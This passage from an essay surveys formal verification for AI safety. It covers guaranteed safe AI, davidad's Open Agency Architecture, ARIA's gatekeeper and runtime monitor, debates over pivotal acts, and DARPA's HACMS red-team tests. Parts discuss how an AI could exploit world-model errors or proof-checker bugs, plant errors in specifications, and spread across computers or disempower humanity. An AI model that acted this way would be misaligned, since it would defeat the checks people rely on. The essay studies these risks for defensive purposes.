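*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, examines the gap between what a user means and what a program does. Its first example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops any number that appeared twice. An AI could prove its program correct under one reading when the user meant the other.

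Experts miss such problems too. GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Changing an "if" to "if and only if" fixed this by also requiring every shared element to appear in the result.

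An automated test caught the mistake. It first checks that the specification accepts the known right answers to a set of examples. Then it makes those answers wrong and counts how many the specification rejects. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. If the test changes this to 2 alone, the faulty specification still accepts it, which reveals the mistake. Across the evaluation, tests of this kind found five faulty or mislabelled specifications that the human labellers had missed.

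The water company would have gained less from such a test. Its engineers would have supplied examples of single packets, and would have included a two-step attack only if somebody had already thought of it. Lahiri accepts this limit because only the user can say whether a specification is right. The practical problem is how to ask the user well. The TiCoder system looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is correct. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. In another experiment, AI-written specifications caught only one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed.

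People also find long formal statements hard to read. In the question-and-answer comments under his outline, davidad hoped that ordinary code review would handle them, because at least three people had reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase. But Google still has to keep patching security flaws, and its reviewers mostly check the work of colleagues who are trying to help. Ammann's thesis treats the problem as central. As AI does more of the proving, more of the remaining trust rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so ARIA spends part of its money on tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions.

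### Adding a model of the world

A proof about software leaves many other causes of failure uncovered. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), engineers used a formal tool to prove that bugs in the onboard software would not cause the failure of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. The proof did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

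To prove something about a landing, engineers would need to describe Mars as well as the program. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues build *guaranteed safe AI* from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification states which of the world model's predicted outcomes are acceptable, ideally after the people affected have deliberated. The verifier calculates how reliably the AI, or its output, meets the specification if the world model is right.

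Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a neural network that nobody can interpret, a set of scientific models that experts have audited, or a description proved faithful to the basic laws of physics. A verifier might run a few tests or produce a proof that a person can follow. One system can mix these levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of society. Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so the model can list a range of actions that someone such as a pedestrian might take, and the verifier must show that the system is safe whichever one happens.

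Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely. Once it has done so, the AI has no reason to continue, whereas MIRI's strawberry-making AI could always keep going by posting more guards.

In ARIA's first thesis, the guarantee has this form:

for every C in I:  P(unsafe outcome, given the AI system and C) ≤ p

Here C is one set of starting conditions, I is the full range of conditions the system might plausibly meet, and p is the highest risk that people will accept. The claim is much stronger than a test result because it must hold for every C in I, so a single C with a risk above p makes it false. Testers who find that an AI's average failure rate on a sample of questions is below p learn little about the questions they left out, and one bad case may not change the average much. The list-adding proof is a special case in which p is zero and I contains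 every possible list.

The thesis also gives an example of how to define "unsafe". The probability that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. This stops the AI from blocking every action just because accidents happen anyway. It also means the AI meets the requirement if it does nothing to stop a preventable disaster.

All of these probabilities come from the model, and the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this with a simple bound. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. With an ε of 1 in 10,000 and a decision every minute, this lower bound is 90 per cent after 1,000 steps (about 17 hours) and 37 per cent after 10,000 steps (about a week). A proved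 risk of 1 in 10,000 inside the model hardly matters next to the risk that the model is wrong.

People have to estimate ε from experience, because no proof can supply it. An estimate from ordinary operation may be far too low for a powerful AI. When an AI searches a huge number of plans for one that looks safe and effective in the model, it tends to favour plans that look good because of errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same effect in specifications, where a measure that tracks harm well in normal life can stop doing so once an AI optimises for it.

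They answer sceptics partly by pointing out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must itself have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This second argument is not enough, because the AI's model could be excellent and still unreadable to people, and ARIA's first thesis requires teams of people to audit the model before anyone relies on it.

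They have a better answer to Goertzel's worry that physicists may revise their theories. The specification can require the system to stay within conditions where present theories are known to be accurate, and unsolved questions such as quantum gravity do not affect how a power station runs. They add that even perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

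### The Open Agency Architecture

In December 2022, Davidad outlined a plan to use these parts to end the acute risk period, a far larger job than a firewall. He called it the Open Agency Architecture, after Eric Drexler's proposal to divide an AI system's work among separate roles. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler stresses that a model of arbitrary ability could fill any of these roles, so safety has to come from how the roles fit together.

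*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, written by Kolly and Segerie and proofread by davidad, explains the steps. AI systems close to AGI would write a model of the world, which Kolly and Segerie compare to a mixture of Google Earth and two video games, and people would check it line by line. Other AI systems would help people express what they want in the model's formal language, and look for futures that meet the formal requirements but that people would hate. Developers would train policies inside the model and verify them. A bargaining procedure would then choose a policy on behalf of the various parties, who would have the final say on whether to use it. That policy would direct many narrow agents, each with a small job and a deadline.

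Davidad's plan depends on the *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis*, which is that people can build a world model accurate enough for the job and still understand it as well as they understand existing science. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad expected this to be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. The model could leave out the deepest physics, because a verified AI would avoid experiments whose results it could not predict. The model would still have to combine many theories at different scales, since nobody can simulate even a single room molecule by molecule.

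Davidad's *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* ("deontic" means to do with what is permitted) is that people can find a list of understandable warning signs that can feasibly all be kept near zero, and that keeping them there makes an existential catastrophe unlikely. He compared this to protecting someone's hearing, which a person who knows nothing about music can do by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Kolly and Segerie report that he was optimistic about finding a list good enough for a few weeks. They thought it risky to rely on one for decades while the system was having a large influence on the world, but davidad's outline suggests a period of decades for the main policy.

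The *Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis* is that developers will be able to verify a trained policy against all this soon enough for the major players to switch to the method. Kolly and Segerie found the progress encouraging because the networks researchers could verify had grown from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to about a million in 2022. But checks on systems that act over time worked only in simple environments.

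Davidad was more confident that training can produce agents that stop by a deadline. Their reward would turn negative if they ran past it, which would give people a shutdown timer even if nobody knows how to build a reliable shutdown button.

He thought that if one of his hypotheses were false, people would find out before they deployed anything, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is convincing for model-checking, because nothing gets deployed without a proof. It is less convincing for the other two hypotheses, because the proof can succeed even if the world model omits something important or the list of warning signs is too short. The problem then appears only in the real world, as it did with the firewall.

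Davidad's main protection against this was to avoid relying on a single model. He wanted to use *infra-Bayesian* methods, which work with a set of probability estimates and judge a plan by the worst of them. Suppose a cooling system needs at least one of its two pumps, and each pump's chance of failing on a given day is unknown but between 1 and 3 per cent. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is between 0.01 and 0.09 per cent. If the limit is 0.05 per cent, someone who assumed a 2 per cent chance for each pump would calculate 0.04 per cent and approve the system. An infra-Bayesian verifier would reject it because 0.09 per cent is over the limit. A wider range makes the approved plans safer, but if it is too wide, no plan passes. Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation that had used these methods, let alone one on this scale.

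### A theorem about strawberries

In the comments, one reader restated the idea as a way to do MIRI's strawberry task. People would build a model with many levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates, and treat it as a set of possible worlds that they hope includes something close to the real one. They would then write a theorem stating that, with fairly high probability in each of those worlds, a certain policy puts the two strawberries on the plate and has no other high-level effect. An untrusted AI would look for the policy and the proof. If the policy contained a hidden harmful scheme, it should show up at the level of strawberries and plates in at least one of the worlds, and the proof would fail.

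This reader is the commenter quoted earlier on how close the plan comes to building and aligning an AGI, and was explaining the plan, not defending it. The AI searching for the policy would also act as an adversary, looking for policies that technically satisfy the theorem.

The theorem would still move the hard part from training the AI to writing the statement. Developers would no longer have to find out the searching AI's goals, which nobody can do reliably today. But they would have to write "no other high-level effect" in a formal language, which is the low-impact problem Arbital lists as unsolved. The reader also suggested that if sets of worlds really do exclude harmful policies while letting sensible ones through, a much smaller example should show this. The reader reported that davidad agreed and had this on his list of things to demonstrate.

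### The gatekeeper

By 2024 davidad considered his outline largely out of date and pointed readers to the first thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA would start more modestly, by trying to show that a gatekeeper could make AI safe enough for specific jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid, and that the resulting system could beat existing methods.

The design limits the capability of AI systems whose output people have to read. Those that help write the world model and the specification should be no more than roughly as capable as a person, and people review every change they propose. The AI that will do the job and the AI that searches for a proof about it can be far beyond human level, because a formally verified checker checks the proof. If the checker accepts it, people can deploy the AI that will do the job.

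After that, a monitor compares what the sensors report with what the world model predicted. If they disagree, the assumptions behind the proof may no longer hold, and a simpler, more cautious backup controller takes over. In one version, the verifier proves before each action only that the backup could still return the system to safety afterwards. If it cannot prove this in time, the backup takes over at once. This is much easier than proving that the clever controller will stay safe indefinitely, but it helps only where the system can reach a safe state, as a power grid can by shedding load. It would not help after an AI had published the recipe for a poison, because the backup could not undo the publication.

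A gatekeeper also enforces whatever specification its owners choose. The thesis conceded that a working method for building AI that provably follows any specification would make deliberate misuse much easier, so it proposed keeping that part of the research secret and giving a wide range of people a say in the specifications.

ARIA has since dropped the gatekeeper as its main goal. Besides the speed of AI progress, Ammann's thesis gives a political reason: international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA had set aside £18m for training such systems. It moved that money to its tools for modelling and proof, and turned to making society more resilient.

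### Dickson and Ammann on proofs about the physical world

Dickson published his criticism of guaranteed safe AI in August 2024. Ammann, who co-wrote the framework paper with Dalrymple and now directs ARIA's programme, later answered him and other critics.

Dickson's most basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Carmakers have spent heavily on formal methods for self-driving cars, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the temperature. A guarantee needs a model that allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for things that couldn't.

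This is a good answer to the complaint that models are approximate, but somebody still has to establish that the model leaves nothing out. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann notes that nobody had a certified limit on the simulation's errors.

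Dickson and Ammann also disagree about what the researchers are promising. Dickson thinks the researchers want guaranteed failure rates of zero, and would find rough estimates of risk much more reasonable. Ammann points out that there are many options in between, such as a proof that a risk is no higher than 1 per cent according to the model. The framework paper's definition explicitly allows for such limits, which supports Ammann. One commenter on Dickson's essay thought his criticism fitted the stronger claims of Tegmark and Omohundro better than those of Dalrymple and colleagues.

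Machines that make DNA are the hardest test for machine-checked guarantees. Dickson argues that precisely predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it for several years in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

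Ammann would settle for an easier question. To show that a virus cannot infect people, researchers could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, modeling only the tiny patch of the cell where they meet. If no pair lets the virus in, the sequence passes. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution, and it is still too hard for present science. It also covers only one way of doing harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells, and the framework paper's specification for this problem includes toxic chemicals, which don't need to enter a cell as a virus does. A machine that only blocks a fixed list of known pathogens would be far easier to verify, but it would not stop new ones.

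Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data to initialize such models. Scientists at Google needed several years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that a model doesn't need complete data if it works with ranges instead of exact predictions. That's true, but missing data widens the ranges, and if they are very wide, the verifier may reject every useful plan.

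Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but much less with the missing models and specifications. Experts have already put millions of hours into those, so he doubts that AGIs at the level of human experts would transform the field, and he thinks an AI that was clever enough would arrive too late to be safe. His argument about hours is weak, because ten thousand copies of a human-level AI, working at human speed, would put in five million hours in about three weeks. They would still have to wait for laboratory experiments, and biology needs many of those. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find holes in them while people keep control, because a misaligned AI working without oversight could plant errors. According to the May 2026 thesis, the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are. Even though the checker removes the need to trust an AI's proofs, people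 must still place some trust in an AI that helps write the models and specifications.

Dickson's last objection is that a valid proof about a machine may not describe the one in front of the buyer, because its circuits could have hidden changes. He thinks buyers would need constant physical inspections to be sure. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would also have to trust the hardware. In 2026 the thesis still listed this among the programme's open problems.

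Dickson and Ammann disagree less about what to do now than their argument suggests. Dickson thinks verified code is well worth having for power plants and water treatment. Ammann doesn't think the method suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals will do, and doesn't offer it as an answer to every danger from AI. The method is meant for systems too dangerous to deal with directly but not yet clever enough to discover new physics and exploit it. Ammann hopes that many narrow applications, each with its own model and specification, could together protect a large part of what society depends on. ARIA has started with cybersecurity, where a proof needs the smallest model of the world.

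## Does safety need one decisive act, or can many contributions add up?

A verified firewall makes one water company safer but doesn't stop the next careless AI project. ARIA hopes many such improvements will together protect much of what society depends on. MIRI's researchers distrusted the idea that small improvements would add up, and they worded their definition of a pivotal act to exclude such improvements.

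Arbital defines a pivotal act as one that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021 researchers were using the term for good events that secure a win or make one far more likely. Curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market don't qualify, because neither would change the danger from AI. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

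Arbital calls "pivotal act" a *guarded* term, one that people will be tempted to stretch and shouldn't. Suppose a funder who worries about extinction offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant knows how to write a paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment, which is much easier than working out how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. When someone objects that unemployed truckers are not an extinction risk, the applicant can answer that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an arms race. Every link may be true, but trucking is only one of many influences on growth. Arbital complains that many strained arguments for calling something a pivotal act contain a step like this, where it is only one of many inputs to "a large pool of goodness". The example of the uploaded researchers avoids this problem because nobody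 else would have any.

Arbital makes the same point in terms of odds, using a card game in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. A joker that permanently kept every ace out of the game would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better. A card that raised the share of red among the remaining aces from 10 to 90 per cent, like the uploads, would be pivotal. A card that slowed the dealing by 1 per cent would not be pivotal. Neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent, although Arbital calls that one highly desirable.

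Yet forty cards of that last kind would raise the chance from 50 to 90 per cent if their effects added up. The definition applies to each act separately, so it leaves open whether many acts that don't meet it could together achieve as much as one that does. Arbital concedes that such a rough classification would be unnecessary if people could reliably quantify each contribution, but doubts that they can.

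In 2022, Raemon complained in the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that delayed AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can count if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, if a second plan is sure to work as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then securing those six years is enough.

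### A machine that can only prove theorems

The oracle from the first section did badly on this test. It proves pre-chosen theorems from the standard axioms of set theory, and nobody sees the proofs. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* reaches this design at the end of a dialogue in which Alice keeps proposing safer question-answering machines and Bob keeps finding fault with them. Bob finally agrees that the system might work, "but unfortunately it's now useless".

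Alice objects that the machine could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob answers that in MIRI's experience, once researchers knew exactly which theorem they wanted, they almost always knew within perhaps a week whether it was true. He says that if they had owned the machine from the beginning, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own would be ahead by only a week or a month.

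His argument has four premises:

1. The machine helps only if people can state a theorem that matters and whose truth they don't already know.
2. In the research needed to make AI safe, people can rarely do this.
3. Most of the work in that research lies in thinking up theorems, not in proving them.
4. If the machine suggests the theorems itself, it regains a rich channel for influencing people, and with it the danger.

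If the premises hold, the machine can be safe or useful, but not both. The second and third premises generalise from one small institute's search for the right concepts in a new subject, and they may not hold for a subject whose concepts are already established.

People can also get more out of yes-or-no answers than Bob acknowledged, as a comment under the dialogue implies. Suppose engineers want a program of exactly 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes) that meets their specification. They ask the AI for a proof that some such program starts with 1. If it gives none, they ask about 0. They then move on to the second bit, and after at most 160,000 questions they have the whole program. But the AI can withhold a proof about 1 to make them choose 0, so the engineers, much like the water company, end up with something that meets the specification but was partly the AI's choice.

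### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Alice's example of a question for the machine was the Riemann hypothesis, and Arbital lists a proof of it among the events that would not change the situation. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to n differs by at most roughly √n from what it would be if each number x were prime at random with probability 1/ln x.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary writing ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof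 is correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

This is about as close as anyone has come to using Arbital's oracle. Experts had vetted the theorem's formal statement, which was already in Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Nobody had to understand the argument or trust Claude. The main differences from the oracle are that people kept the proof and that Alpöge guided Claude through months of work.

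Arbital's classification has held up so far, since the proof has neither ended the acute risk period nor solved alignment. The answer alone added little new, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true and an earlier AI result already had most of the same consequences for number theory, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Much of the remaining value is in the ideas inside the proof, which the oracle would have discarded. Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects people to need years to extract them.

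But Arbital chose the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a theorem that would not help, so the example provides little evidence about theorems that people choose because they would help.

The result is stronger evidence of how capable AI has become. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of enriched uranium. In the card game, this would mean that the aces are close but their colours have not changed. Williams also raises the possibility that such ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. That would be good news for the provable-safety programmes, because they mostly need AI for mathematics and code.

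Bob's third premise looks weaker after October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are very hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, as saying that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". People had already stated the conjecture, but the AI still had to invent a new mathematical object to prove it. Proving can therefore include much of the invention that Bob counted as separate work.

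Bob could reply that a person, Subhash Khot, still had to think of the conjecture. The other results Aaronson picks out also fit Bob's forecast about which fields would gain, because they answer precise questions, some open since the 1990s.

One of them also shows that a "yes" answer alone can have little practical use. It settles a question about quantum computing that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected. The proof shows that a certain aid to computation always exists but gives no efficient way to construct it, so nobody can yet use the aid for the applications Aaronson has in mind.

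### Theorems that people can state in advance

In software security, engineers often know what they want to prove before anyone has found a proof or even written the program. For example, they can write down that a program must never read memory outside its list, or that no command from the internet may reach a pump.

Lean itself provided an example in 2026. It relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every proof. According to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and the number found in the kernel and other proof checkers spiked. Some people worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof might look for such a bug and exploit it instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any AI do this unasked, but he thought something had to be done. More checkers would help, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others, and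 a public comparison now includes 36. But Breitner thought the real fix was a checker with a proof of its own correctness. He had just created one, con-leche, when Alpöge's proof appeared, and the community used it to check the Riemann hypothesis.

The theorem that a checker never accepts an invalid proof was worth stating long before anyone could prove it. Even Arbital's strictest oracle would be useful to people who already have the program, because they only need to know that the proof exists. Bob's second premise is therefore false for software, even if it was true for MIRI's research.

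Arbital said that if a reader thought of a use for the oracle that put the world on a direct path to winning, MIRI would make the oracle a research priority. Neither a verified proof checker nor a verified firewall is such a use on its own. Each adds a little to a large pool of good things, so Arbital's objection to hardening still applies even though useful theorems are no longer scarce.

### Yudkowsky on weak pivotal acts

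In 2022 Yudkowsky generalized that complaint: "There are no pivotal weak acts." A weak pivotal act would use an AI too limited to be dangerous, but still prevent every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. He said that nobody in the field had named one because there aren't any.

He argued that the other developers do not want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as the people who would like to stop them. If those people could do it without AI, they could do it today. They would therefore need an AI to do something they could not work out for themselves, and an AI that can do that is too capable for weakness alone to make it safe. His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. He used it to be frank about how frightening an act of the necessary size would be, not to recommend it. An act that frightens nobody, such as using GPT-4 to improve public debate,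 would not stop a rival laboratory.

This reasoning leaves out jobs that people can't complete because of their size rather than their difficulty. Experts can verify a small program today, but there are far too few of them to verify all the software that matters. Many copies of an AI that was only as good as those experts could make up for the shortage, and the AI wouldn't need to be able to outwit people.

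Yudkowsky could answer that hardening would still leave rival laboratories free to build AGI. That is true, so hardening fails his test as he states it, which requires an act that prevents dangerous AGI. Hardening is supposed to limit what a dangerous AGI can do.

### Christiano's case for many contributions

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agreed with much of Yudkowsky's bleak picture. He thought that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that persuading the whole world not to build it would be hard. But he called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He argued that aligned AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively.

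Free energy here means untaken opportunities, such as unfixed security flaws or profitable businesses nobody has started. If aligned AIs have already fixed the flaws and started the businesses, a hostile newcomer has less to exploit, even though no single repair made much difference. On this view, hardening reduces risk long before it is finished.

Christiano also expected AI to be useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous, partly because he thought that "in virtually every domain" checking an idea is much easier than having it. Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case. Ideas that a program can't check may be harder to verify. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games proof impossible to read without help from an AI, and although a proof checker can certify such a result, no similar program can certify a proposal for aligning AI.

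Christiano also objected that many of Yudkowsky's examples require one AI laboratory to gain overwhelming force and use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same force would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and governments would see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano considered ordinary political influence more promising, although he admitted that such a policy change would be an unusual success by historical standards.

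Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought that even complete success at alignment would not remove the need for a pivotal act. If attacking is easier than defending, it is not enough for aligned AIs to be as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones. Christiano accepted that the world might eventually need much stronger coordination, perhaps even a world government. But he expected states to get there gradually, through better defences, laws and treaties, and he thought that in the meantime AIs could do decades' worth of thinking or more in a few calendar years. Much therefore depends on whether piecemeal defences can hold until that coordination is in place.

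### What a planned act does to everyone else

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in a post on "pivotal act" intentions, and again in a second post, that planning a pivotal act could do harm long before anyone had the AI to carry it out. If a laboratory intends to burn everyone else's GPUs, its rivals will fear that it is about to destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to carry out their own pivotal acts first. The laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to violate property rights and national borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company.

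One reader replied that a laboratory's plans hardly matter, because once it had an aligned AGI, it would follow the AGI's advice. This does little to reassure rivals who have to decide how fast to go before anyone has an aligned AGI.

Critch (2022) still wanted to change humanity's course, but proposed in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many institutions could bring about such a "pivotal outcome" together. His example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but a pivotal process if states and companies each designed, built and installed parts of it. Critch thought a process would be safer, because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier, because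 it would cause less alarm. He didn't predict that it would succeed, and he asked readers to assume that the immune system would be enough.

Yudkowsky did not take this for granted. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that AGIs with superhuman security skills had rewritten every system to be formally unhackable, even by attacks such as Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of its chips. He also asked who would control the pulse devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He thought the plan sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer.

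A commenter who worked on hardware and software systems thought that Yudkowsky was overstating the threat from Rowhammer. To use it, an attacker has to know the target's exact hardware and software and get the target to run the attacker's code. A device that runs only fixed code, accepts only a few kinds of authenticated message and compares the results of three separate computers gives an attacker almost nothing to exploit. The part that looks for rogue AIs is much harder to protect, because it has to read whatever traffic an attacker sends. It could also fail without being hacked, by not recognising a rogue AI. So the part of Critch's example that resembles verified infrastructure is more plausible than the part that has to recognise rogue AIs.

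Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes as another option but objected to making pivotal acts taboo. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that humanity will need a pivotal act, he argued, people should be able to plan for it openly. He also distinguished between a plan that is unlikely to cause a disaster and a plan that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm faulty tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. A cautious AI project with many partners and procedures might likewise do no damage itself but be too slow to prevent others from doing damage.

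### Adding up to a threshold

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected to the term because it stops people from asking which small shifts would "in aggregate move the equilibrium". He compared AI safety to the safety of a nuclear power station, which comes mostly from layers of protection that stop one failure from leading to the next, though heroic firefighters can sometimes prevent a disaster. If a station has five barriers that each fail independently one time in ten, all five fail together once in 100,000 times.

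Bensinger answered that no one can tell from a general rule about complex systems whether AGI is an exception. He compared a pivotal act to the key for a particular lock, which a collection of nearly right keys will not open. He gave about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that, if anything saves the future, it will be a process. Kulveit gave about the same odds to acts that people plan as pivotal. Raemon, who had defended the strict definition, took a position between them. He thought that a group of plans might work together without any one of them being decisive, but that many vague plans would fail even together.

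Small improvements can have a sudden combined effect in some systems. Suppose each computer a hostile AI takes over lets it take over 1.2 more on average. In the fiftieth round, it takes over about 9,000 computers (1.2^50). An improvement that blocks a tenth of these takeovers lowers the average to 1.08, and the AI still spreads, though more slowly. A second improvement that blocks a tenth of the remaining takeovers lowers it to 0.972, and the spread now dies out after about 36 computers on average, including the first. Neither improvement would have been enough alone, so the second is pivotal only in the sense that people made it later.

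This arithmetic understates the difficulty of hardening, because an intelligent attacker looks for the computers that nobody has improved and can try to defeat several barriers in the same way, so the barriers' failures are not independent. The attacker may also have routes that do not involve computers. If any one of a hundred routes is enough to cause catastrophe, closing ninety-nine may help very little. The case for hardening therefore depends on whether enough improvements, none of them decisive, can push every route to catastrophe below its threshold and keep it there as attackers become more capable.

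## Verified software as defence: what has been built, at what cost

Small improvements add up to safety only if each one withstands a skilled attacker. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the fullest test of this in the 2010s. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme put verified software into working vehicles and had professionals try to break in. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the results. Its account is not neutral, since Fisher started the programme at DARPA. She now leads ARIA, which is funding a similar effort with AI.

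### A quadcopter and a helicopter

Hackers had already got into several kinds of vehicle. In 2011 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage made a song that played normally on a PC but caused a car's CD player to write past the end of a block of memory, which let them run their own code. The bug was the same kind as the wrong `i <= n` in the list-adding program. The car's computers could all communicate, so an attacker who got into the CD player could also reach the brakes.

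The HACMS aircraft team worked on a small commercial quadcopter with publicly available code and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots or fly without them. The attackers, a "Red Team" of professional penetration testers, had the source code, the design documents and six weeks for each attempt. They had no physical access to the vehicles, because DARPA cared most about remote attacks, which can hit many machines at once. Everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

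The Red Team began with the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. It connected to the quadcopter in mid-flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

Over the next 16 months the researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software, which came to about 80,000 lines. They did not prove that every line did the right thing. They wrote much of the code in Ivory, a new language that rules out memory errors, and then proved three facts about the system as a whole:

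- It never makes a memory error.
- It drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches it will eventually get through to the motors.

The rebuilt quadcopter could do almost everything the original could, and this time the Red Team spent six weeks on it without getting in.

Real systems also contain software that nobody is going to rewrite. For the next round, the researchers added an ordinary Linux system running a camera application, neither of them verified, on the same computer as the code that talks to the ground station. They separated the Linux system from that code with seL4, a verified *microkernel* (the innermost part of an operating system, which decides what each program may touch). The Red Team now started inside the aircraft, with full administrator rights over the Linux side. After six weeks, it had not broken out of that side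 or disturbed the flight of either aircraft. In one test, it attacked from on board during a quadcopter flight and wiped out the camera application, but the quadcopter flew on as before. Boeing's engineers had done most of the work on the helicopter, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

In the last round, the helicopter got a *geofence*, a module that overrides everything else to keep it inside its permitted area. DARPA tested the geofence against malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker and against a camera that arrived with malware already installed. Neither attack could get the helicopter out of that area.

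These tests do not show how much of the protection came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and the researchers gave it a new processor, a safer language, authentication and separate partitions along with the proofs. Nobody asked the Red Team to attack a quadcopter secured by good engineering without proofs. The attackers were also human, and they were working about a decade ago. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have now beaten the hardest hacking exercise that AISI has built. A better attacker cannot make a valid proof invalid, but is more likely to find an assumption in it that is false in practice.

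DARPA reports that parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have adopted the tools.

### Where a verified compiler still had bugs

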